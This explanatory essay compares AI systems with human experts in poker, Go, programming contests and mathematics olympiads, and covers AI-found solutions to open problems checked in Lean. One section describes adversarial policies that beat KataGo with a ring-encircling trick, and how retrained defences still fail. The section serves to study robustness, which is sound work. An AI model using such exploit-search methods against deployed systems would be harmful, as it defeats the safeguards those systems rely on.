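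To compare skill at poker, researchers can play many hands or remove some of the luck. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The organisers dealt each hand twice with the cards swapped, so whenever the program had good cards against one professional, another had the same cards against the program.

Two years later, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of the six-player game against five professionals at a time. Brown and Sandholm estimated how much each deal had helped or hurt the players and subtracted that from the result. Pluribus won about 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. Raw results have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, so without the correction they would have needed about 160,000 hands to get an error that small.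 The lead was slightly less than two standard errors, which is respectable evidence but much weaker than the evidence in chess.

### How a weak player can beat a superhuman Go program

Elo's formula treats playing strength as a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Go programs have broken this rule. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo stronger than any person. Under Elo's formula, that score would place it about 600 points above KataGo. Yet amateurs could easily beat the new program, and those same amateurs would lose badly to KataGo.

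The opponent wins by letting KataGo surround one of the opponent's groups with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn this method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

KataGo is still better than every person in the usual sense. It virtually always beats opponents who are trying to play good Go, and the ring trick is poor play against anybody who sees it coming. A tournament measures this average strength but gives little information about the worst case, because human contestants have neither the time nor the means to search for a flaw that may not exist. Wang and colleagues' program could search for one because it practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that never learned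 from its losses. A professional who played the same stranger repeatedly and forgot every game might also turn out to have exploitable habits. Still, a good player who lost a ring of stones this way would probably notice what had happened by the second or third game.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others, training the program against a series of new attackers and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91% of their games against the version trained on the added positions. Most of the successful attacks were again variants of the ring.

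Programming and mathematics contests measure average strength too. The organisers want problems that separate good contestants from very good ones, and they don't normally look for the problem that a particular model handles worst.

### AtCoder

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo each year. In the algorithm division, contestants solve mathematically difficult problems with exact solutions. In the heuristic division, they work on one open-ended task with no known best answer and write programs that score as highly as they can.

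In 2025 OpenAI entered an internal model in the heuristic division. It ran for ten hours without human help and under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The model led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it and won. The model finished ahead of the other 11 finalists. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives Dębiak's score as 1,812,272,558,909 and the model's as 1,654,675,725,406, a lead of about 9.5%. That margin measures how much better his program did on this task, not how much better he is at programming, and the order might have been different on another task.

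An AI first won one of AtCoder's heuristic contests outright that December, when an agent entered by the Japanese company Sakana AI beat all 804 human participants in an ordinary four-hour round. The task was to plan production in an imaginary economy where some machines make apples and others make the machines that make apples. The agent submitted nothing for two hours, then went straight into first place. Its program built a rough plan and improved it by trying many changes, including some that rearranged much of the plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, had expected language models to do badly on it. He was impressed by the result, but thought people still showed better judgement in the first stage and that the agent had made up for this with an enormous amount of trial and error.

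This was the agent's first win after entering many of these contests. Its rating across all of them, equivalent to 66th place among active users, is a better guide to how strong it was at the time. A contestant who enters often enough and publicises the best result will look stronger than they are.

The 2026 finals were much more one-sided. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak says that OpenAI "completely demolished human competitors" in the heuristic division, even though the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help people. He guesses that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, but stresses that this is hard to predict.

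The rules also made it harder to win by rapid guessing. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required contestants to wait at least five minutes between submissions and barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. Afterwards AtCoder ran each contestant's last valid program on new inputs, so a program that did well only on the contest's inputs would have dropped in the ranking. Anyone who beat the AI and finished first would have received 600,000 yen on top of the million-yen first prize.

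In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points and the runner-up 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). After two hours, the system had failed several times on the two hardest problems, D and E, and no person had solved more than one problem. The system took about three hours to solve D. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier its systems couldn't have solved most of these problems.

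OpenAI sponsored the event in both years. This is less of a concern than it would be if a panel had judged the programs' elegance, because AtCoder scored them by running them. The system had no internet access, and a small amount of surrounding software let it use more computing power during the contest. The two divisions together had only six problems, which is a small sample, but the wide margins make the result hard to attribute to luck, especially on two problems that none of the other contestants solved.

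### The student programming contests

University teams compete each year at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Each team of three students shares one computer for five hours, and a problem counts only if their program passes every hidden test. At the 2025 World Finals in Baku, 139 teams attempted 12 problems. The winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, and two other teams solved 10 (CPHOF, 2025).

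OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that an official ICPC judge evaluated the system's programs in parallel with the human entries. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest (Willison, 2025). The system could run code but had no internet access. It needed one submission for each of 11 problems and nine for the other, according to a forum thread by jonathanirvings (2025).

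Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that Google DeepMind's entry, a version of Gemini, solved ten problems, including one about sending liquid through a network of ducts that no university team solved. Human teams solved the two problems that Gemini missed. Lin and Cheng say that Gemini would have ranked second, because its total time was 677 minutes and ICPC breaks ties by time. This seems right. The rules add a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission before a correct one, and Gemini made 17 submissions for its ten problems. Even if the 677 minutes left out seven penalties, the total would be 817 minutes, well below the 1,116 of the University of Tokyo team that came second.

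Gemini and OpenAI's system competed under different conditions from the student teams, who worked in the contest hall and shared a keyboard. Gemini worked from a remote online environment, started ten minutes after the students, and used several agents to propose and test solutions to each problem. A comment in the forum thread quotes a statement that OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but didn't examine the system that produced them.

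The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest for school students, who compete individually. OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and behind only five of the 330 human participants in 2025. In 2026 a system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of the nearly 400 contestants scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

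NVIDIA's system worked on the problems during the contest, before they became public. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it had two five-hour sessions, no internet access and at most 50 submissions per problem, as the contestants did. The contest's own submission platform scored the programs. But NVIDIA wasn't an official contestant and nobody from the IOI supervised the run, so the only evidence that it followed the other rules is the company's own account.

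Ficek and colleagues later ran a more general version of the system five times on the same problems. Its average score, 521.72, was also above the best contestant's score, but its lowest, 495.0, was slightly below that. The system was therefore probably stronger than the best contestant on these problems, but it could have lost a single contest.

### The mathematics olympiads of 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is for school students under 20. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems and write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. A solution with a correct final answer can lose most of its points if the argument has a gap, so scoring depends on expert human readers, unlike in a programming contest.

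At the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary language, wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit, and scored 35, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model. The best students still scored higher, with five of the 630 contestants getting full marks, according to Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

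Google and OpenAI reported identical scores, but only Google's was official. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI didn't enter the competition. It ran its own test after seeing how the model did on related tasks, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that former IMO medallists graded the proofs. Former medallists can recognise a valid proof, but a company that tests privately can withhold a bad score, so the public may see only the good ones.

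The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) objects even to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few individual graders is different from grading through channels that all the officials have endorsed. It calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the conditions. The IMO's president publicly confirmed Google's 35 points, which answers part of the objection, but the IMO checked only the proofs and did not validate the system or process that produced them.

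The 2025 scores were also less informative than the gold medals suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The systems solved five problems rated between 5 and 25, about as hard as problems that earlier AI systems had already solved. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Any system with ability between those levels would have scored 35 points. Epoch AI was still impressed by the systems' reliability, because each had one chance to submit and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

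At the mathematics olympiad in Shanghai in July 2026, AI systems got the full 42 marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, announced this score for its model dots-note-3.0, and Huawei announced it for its system Celia. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family. The Standard (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the olympiad's organisers graded its work and that the rules prohibited human intervention.

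Other 2026 scores came from different setups. NVIDIA entered officially and scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which presents a way of organising long-running agents, reports five models' attempts at the published problems. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in AutoFyn and in Anthropic's own coding agent. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models himself and reported 42 for each.

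| System | Score | Who graded it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company | problems supplied after the students' exam, set time limit, no human help |
| Celia (Huawei) | 42 | announced by Huawei; The Standard names no grader | problems supplied after the students' exam, set time limit |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 30 | official IMO graders | official entry, 4.5 hours per day, no internet or other tools |
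| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | a different AI model, with three past medallists reviewing its reports | unofficial; each problem earned 7 for a complete proof or 0 |
| four models tested by Das | 42 each | no grader named | unofficial; Das ran the test himself |

NVIDIA's score is the lowest in the table but the best documented. The system lost 12 points, all on Problems 3 and 6, where it scored one out of seven on each. People also found these problems hard. In the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), one member of the six-person British team scored 42, while the other five got no more than one point each on either problem. One of those five won gold with 29, with nearly the same marks as NVIDIA's system on each problem.

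The same entry shows why the choice of grader matters. Before submitting, NVIDIA's system used its own models to grade the proofs, and they scored the full set at about 32 points. A separate jury of models that NVIDIA used after the contest gave about the same score. The official graders gave 30, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues think the models miss the same errors. With a cutoff of 29, a two-point error could decide a medal, and a second model can't be relied on to catch it. This is a reason to give the official grades more weight than Das's test, and to value the medallists' review in the AutoFyn report.

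At the 2026 olympiad, AI systems tied with seven students on a perfect score, and the exam can't show which of them could have solved harder problems, so the result doesn't establish that AI is better than every contestant. The contestants are also teenagers. They are extraordinarily good for their age, but an adult research mathematician who had kept in practice might beat many of them. The programming finals are better evidence that AI outperforms people, because there the AI finished ahead of adult champions who had room to score higher.

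### The same clock with unequal resources

Contests limit time, but not how much work can be done in it. For each olympiad problem, NVIDIA's system started with 384 separate attempts at a proof, had other copies of the models criticise them, and revised the most promising ones for up to eight rounds. The full run used about 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's advanced chips. Fitting that into the contest's nine hours, during which each student works alone on paper, would take more than 500 chips running continuously.

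Giving the system more time improved its results, but not in proportion to the time added. Within the first 100 minutes, the system had produced all six of the proofs that NVIDIA submitted, and the remaining hours added nothing to the score. The team let it continue after the deadline, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes it produced a better attempt at Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave that attempt four points out of seven. Problem 3 never improved.

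Parallel attempts made a much larger difference in programming. At the 2026 IOI, NVIDIA used up to 760 chips at once. It generated 200 candidate programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, and submitted ten from each round. It therefore chose its 50 submissions for a problem from as many as 1,800 programs. A student also has 50 submissions, but can't write 1,800 programs during the contest and pick the best. Ficek and colleagues say that the result is not an equal-resource comparison.

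In their experiments on the previous year's problems, the general version of their large model scored 304 with one attempt per problem, far short of the 438.3 needed for gold. With five rounds of attempts and the scores from each round as feedback, it scored 502. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several IOI tasks with only one attempt at each. On one task, Prisoner Challenge, which was scored out of 100, the model finished 28.6 points above the average contestant. On another, Message, it scored below average. The human contestants had five hours for three tasks and could correct their mistakes, so this comparison was unfair to the model rather than to the people.

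The software around a model matters in mathematics as well. In the AutoFyn tests, the same Chinese model, GLM 5.2, averaged 20.7 points at the 2026 olympiad when run in its provider's coding agent and 32.0 when run in AutoFyn. Under that year's boundaries, the first score would earn bronze and the second gold. Strictly speaking, the contestant in these events is a system of model, software and hardware, so a claim that "GPT" or "GLM" beat people credits only part of it.

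Whether it is unfair for a model to use many chips and many attempts depends on what the contest is meant to establish. If the question is whether a machine exists that can solve these problems in five hours, the number of chips doesn't matter, just as nobody discounts a chess program's wins because it examines millions of positions. But the number of attempts matters a great deal if the question is whether a model reasons better than a person, because a model that is right once in 200 tries and has a good way to pick out the correct answer can get the same score as one that is right every time.

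Employers need to know what these systems cost, but few companies publish the figure. Sakana AI reported that its winning run made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google and cost about $1,300 for four hours. That is more than most programmers earn in an afternoon, but a company with a valuable scheduling problem could probably afford it. Better use of small models can also lower costs. Ficek and colleagues' smaller model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 468 points on the 2025 IOI problems with 50 submissions, enough for gold.

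Unlike machines, people tire and get nervous, and no rule could remove these disadvantages. Dębiak said he was "barely alive" after his ten-hour win in 2025. To test how well people think when they are rested, an organiser would have to spread the contest over more days. That might not be a fairer comparison, since many real deadlines also leave people tired.

### Problems that somebody else has chosen

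Contest organisers do much of the intellectual work before the contest begins. They find a question that has an answer and state it unambiguously. They usually know a solution and have judged that a strong contestant could find one in a few hours. In a heuristic contest, the best answer is unknown, but an exact formula determines the score. Contestants never have to wonder whether the problem is worth solving or can be solved, as research mathematicians do, and engineers whose clients aren't sure what they want.

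Unseen contest problems are also only partly novel, because they often use familiar subjects and standard tricks. For training, Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions over two decades and from online programming sites. Each problem had tests that could score an answer automatically. Human contestants also study old problems, but not as many as 22,000. Few other kinds of work have an archive like this, and Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply beyond competitive programming.

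Contests are short, too. The olympiads and the ICPC allow between five and ten hours in total, and AtCoder's heuristic contests last from four hours to two weeks. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the AtCoder contests, said Sakana AI's agent did especially well in the short ones, and the company says it still has to work on tasks lasting several days. OpenAI's win in the two-day heuristic final suggests that AI got better at longer contests within months. But even a two-week contest has one fixed goal and a program that scores every submission. In a year-long project, people may discover halfway through that they have been working on the wrong problem, and contests don't test the ability to notice this.

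## Open problems solved with answers anyone can check

Unlike most contest problems, an open problem is a question that nobody is known to have answered. Researchers don't have to recruit people for the comparison, because people have already tried and failed, sometimes for more than a century. A machine that produces a correct answer has therefore done something no person had managed. AI systems did this hundreds of times in autumn 2026.

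### Everyone who tried and failed

It's hard to say how much effort people put into an open problem before an AI solved it, so the result isn't necessarily a stronger comparison than a contest, even if it sounds like one. Specialists may have worked on a famous problem for generations, while an obscure one may have had only a few afternoons of a graduate student's time. Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts, so there is no good record of who tried what.

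What mathematicians believe about a conjecture also affects what they look for. In the 1940s Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the largest possible number grows barely faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The Decoder reports that the best upper bound had not changed since 1984 and that the solution needed tools from a distant field. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the work for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. Someone who is sure a conjecture is true looks for a proof, so decades of failure may include little searching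 for a counterexample.

Computer scientists have long treated the failure to find a fast algorithm as weak evidence that a problem is hard. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a two-year-old draft on why people believe several conjectures of this kind. For each conjecture, the draft includes the reason that many people have looked for a fast algorithm without finding one, which it calls "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had the same kind of support and turned out to be false.

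Some problems described as open have already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions in published papers, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts. That is useful work, but it shows skill at searching the literature, since other people had done the mathematics.

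Comparing AI with people on open problems is also biased in AI's favor, and more careful checking can't remove that bias. A list of open problems leaves out everything people have solved, so people score zero on it by definition. A machine that solves one in ten of the listed problems has outperformed people on that list, but it may still be worse at mathematics in general.

### The results of autumn 2026

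These are the best-known results, in the order in which they became public:

| Problem | Date in 2026 | What the proof establishes | Computer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | the equations of fluid flow can break down in three dimensions | Lean |
| Matrix multiplication | 6 October and 24 November | multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations, and no fewer | Lean |
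| Local smoothing conjecture | 26 October | a limit on how sharply waves can focus | Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | the hypothesis is false | Lean, for two separate proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | the count of prime numbers stays very close to a known estimate | Lean |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | no short calculation gives the permanent of a matrix | Lean, for two separate proofs |

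The Navier–Stokes result settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents, which found a case where the equations "blow up", meaning that a quantity in the fluid becomes infinite. People had already come close. On 15 August, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had proved a similar breakdown for the simpler Euler equations, using Anthropic's models and an approach devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American calls that proof a key step towards the full problem.

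The method taught in school for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations, and decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, on 6 October. Outside researchers have since re-proved that result. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI's November paper proves that no method can go below 9/4, though many researchers had expected the exponent to fall to 2 eventually.

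Mathematicians posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. OpenAI's model found a proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. People had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025, and the new proof settles it in every dimension. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

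VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. If a matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of the same products, except that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign. A computer can find the determinant quickly by combining rows so that most terms cancel, but this doesn't work for the permanent. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that, whatever the method, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Such a proof is short enough to check, even though it covers every possible method and nobody could try them all.

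Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below a number *x* is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A specialist working with a model therefore succeeded where specialists alone had failed, but the proof is weaker evidence about what the model could have done without Alpöge.

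### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis involved far less human guidance. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has at most three conditions, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false", and is satisfied when at least one holds.

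As with Sudoku, checking a proposed answer is easy, but finding one can be very hard. With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible choices, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. People had found much faster methods, the best of which took roughly 1.31^*n* steps. That is still exponential, because each extra variable adds about 31% to the time, however many there already are.

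In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis that progress of this kind must stop somewhere. Formally, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles. A subexponential algorithm would disprove the hypothesis. Such an algorithm takes 2^(*o*(*n*)) steps, where *o*(*n*) stands for anything that becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. The percentage that each extra variable adds to the number of steps therefore eventually falls below 31%, then below 1%, and below any other percentage.

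OpenAI's model found one. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, for a puzzle with *n* variables and *m* clauses, as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The running time depends on the fraction log log *n* / √log *n*, which approaches zero very slowly. If the logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden by the O is 1, then at 65,536 variables log *n* is 16 and log log *n* is 4, so the fraction is 4/4 and the algorithm is no faster than trying every choice. Under the same assumptions, at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits, the fraction is 8/16. The algorithm then takes 2^(0.5*n*) steps, which is still more than the older method's 1.31^*n*, or about 2^(0.39*n*).

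The real algorithm is even less practical than that. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own settings, that the version achieving the stated bound does anything cleverer than exhaustive search only once a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method that practical solvers use, which learns a new clause from each dead end.

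The importance of the result is therefore theoretical. Many papers had shown that if the hypothesis holds, some other problem has no fast algorithm. One such problem is finding *k* people who all know one another in a group of *n*. Trying every set of *k* takes about *n*^*k* steps, and the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could be much faster. That conclusion may still be true, but it needs a new proof. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

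Anthropic refuted the hypothesis separately. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. The company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Because two companies' models reached the same result within weeks, it is unlikely to be a lucky guess by one of them.

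People still contributed a good deal. They had posed the question and developed the theory around it, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works. Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds, and Fortnow recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof. But the models found the algorithm, which people had failed to do for 27 years.

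### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Human referees can take months to read a long proof, and they sometimes miss errors. All the results in the table have a version in Lean, a proof assistant. In Lean, a theorem is a formal statement, and its proof is an expression built from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems by a fixed set of rules. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that the expression follows these rules and proves the stated theorem. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses, so a reader can make sure that none of them assumes the conclusion.

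People still have to check the statement being proved. For example, the theorem that there are infinitely many primes can be stated formally as "for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* greater than *n*." If someone forgets to require that *p* is prime, Lean will accept *n* + 1 as the answer for every *n*. The proof is then valid, but it shows only that there is no largest number. Real mistakes are harder to spot because they can be several layers down in the definitions. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to compare the theorem in Alpöge's files with Riemann's.

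That job was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has about 17 million lines of code, but the statement is short. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean, so the standard version did not come from Alpöge or Claude. The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the software and the library, endorsed the proof. In principle, a reader who trusts the kernel needs to understand only the statement and the definitions behind it. This is an extreme case of the asymmetry of verification, because people can confirm that the proof is right without being able to follow it.

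Claims about running time are harder to state formally, because the statement has to define a computer and what counts as one step. A careless definition might let a machine look up the answer in a single step. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a calculation that only compares bits and combines yes-or-no results. Anyone in the field would accept at a glance that it is fast, but proving this in Lean is very complicated. OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses what OpenAI intended and that its bound is still subexponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

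A proof can also be correct without teaching anybody much. *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how Fortnow, as a new graduate student in 1985, spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof. His adviser asked for the intuition instead of the steps. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. A Lean check leaves everyone in the same position, knowing that the steps are valid but lacking the intuition behind them. According to Alberto Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

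People also have to judge whether a result matters. The difficulty of the proof doesn't settle that, and no program can check an expert's opinion of it. Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls that theorem the year's most important in computational complexity for now, although most experts already believed it. Bloom was somewhat less surprised by the unit-distance result once he learned that it was a disproof, and even less surprised when he saw the construction.

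### Seeds and ciphers

Some answers are much easier to check than a proof. Many secure websites rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. Several widely used curves come from numbers called seeds, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that gave curves with a secret weakness. In 2023, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding out where the seeds came from.

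Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model had taken less than half an hour to work out where the curves' published seeds came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Anyone can start the same generator with the same time and compare its output with the published seeds. Valsorda did this, and the output matched.

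A coincidence is practically impossible. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong guess has a 1 in 2^160 chance of reproducing it. Even if the model had tried a billion billion (about 2^60) combinations of generator and clock time, the chance of matching a given seed by luck would be about 1 in 2^100. Checking the match requires neither a specialist nor trust in Anthropic. The match makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, though it can't show what the NSA intended.

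An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people spent three years guessing phrases, with a reward on offer. They were searching in the wrong place. The model deserves credit for searching elsewhere, but the earlier failures are weak evidence of how hard the problem was.

Solutions to historical ciphers can be checked, but less strictly. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of these ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped solve most of them since mid-September.

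A coded message usually has no published solution to compare with, so people check a proposed one by seeing whether the decoded text makes sense. This check is stronger for longer messages. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. Most strings of letters aren't English, and on a common estimate each letter of the message supplies about 3.2 bits of evidence against a wrong key. It therefore takes about 28 letters (88 divided by 3.2) to single out the right key. A much shorter message could have several sensible readings, but a key that turns a whole page of symbols into clear English is almost certainly right.

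Military ciphers often used separate numbers for names and common words, which made the key much larger. If a number occurs only once, nothing else in the letter confirms a guess at its meaning. Language models are very good at filling these gaps plausibly, so a fluent translation may be right overall but wrong about a name or a place. Historians can compare these details with other letters from the same campaign. There was also less human competition here than in mathematics, since many of these ciphers had attracted only a few enthusiasts.

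### The attempts that failed

We can't calculate a system's success rate without knowing how many problems it failed to solve, and companies have often left that number out. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions it announced in the summer, a success rate of 2%. The source was anonymous, so the figure isn't reliable, but there was little other evidence of the success rate for that release.

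OpenAI did better in October, when it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, along with the matrix result and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

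OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product. That average excludes failed attempts. If all 4,000 attempts took about as long, each solved problem took roughly 32 hours in total. That is still very little time for a question that professional mathematicians had left open, and few of them could expect to solve one in eleven open problems in any amount of time. But this success rate depends on which problems OpenAI picked, and it would probably have been lower if the list had included more famous ones.

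Researchers can avoid the bias in lists of open problems by using questions with recent, unpublished answers. First Proof, a project by Martin Hairer, Daniel Spielman, Lauren Williams and other mathematicians, works this way. Its first set, released in February 2026, had ten questions from the mathematicians' own research. They had already proved the answers and kept the proofs encrypted for a short time while AI systems tried the questions. This removes the risk that a model will find the answer in a published paper, and every failure counts. But it also favors people in the comparison, because somebody in the group had already answered every question.

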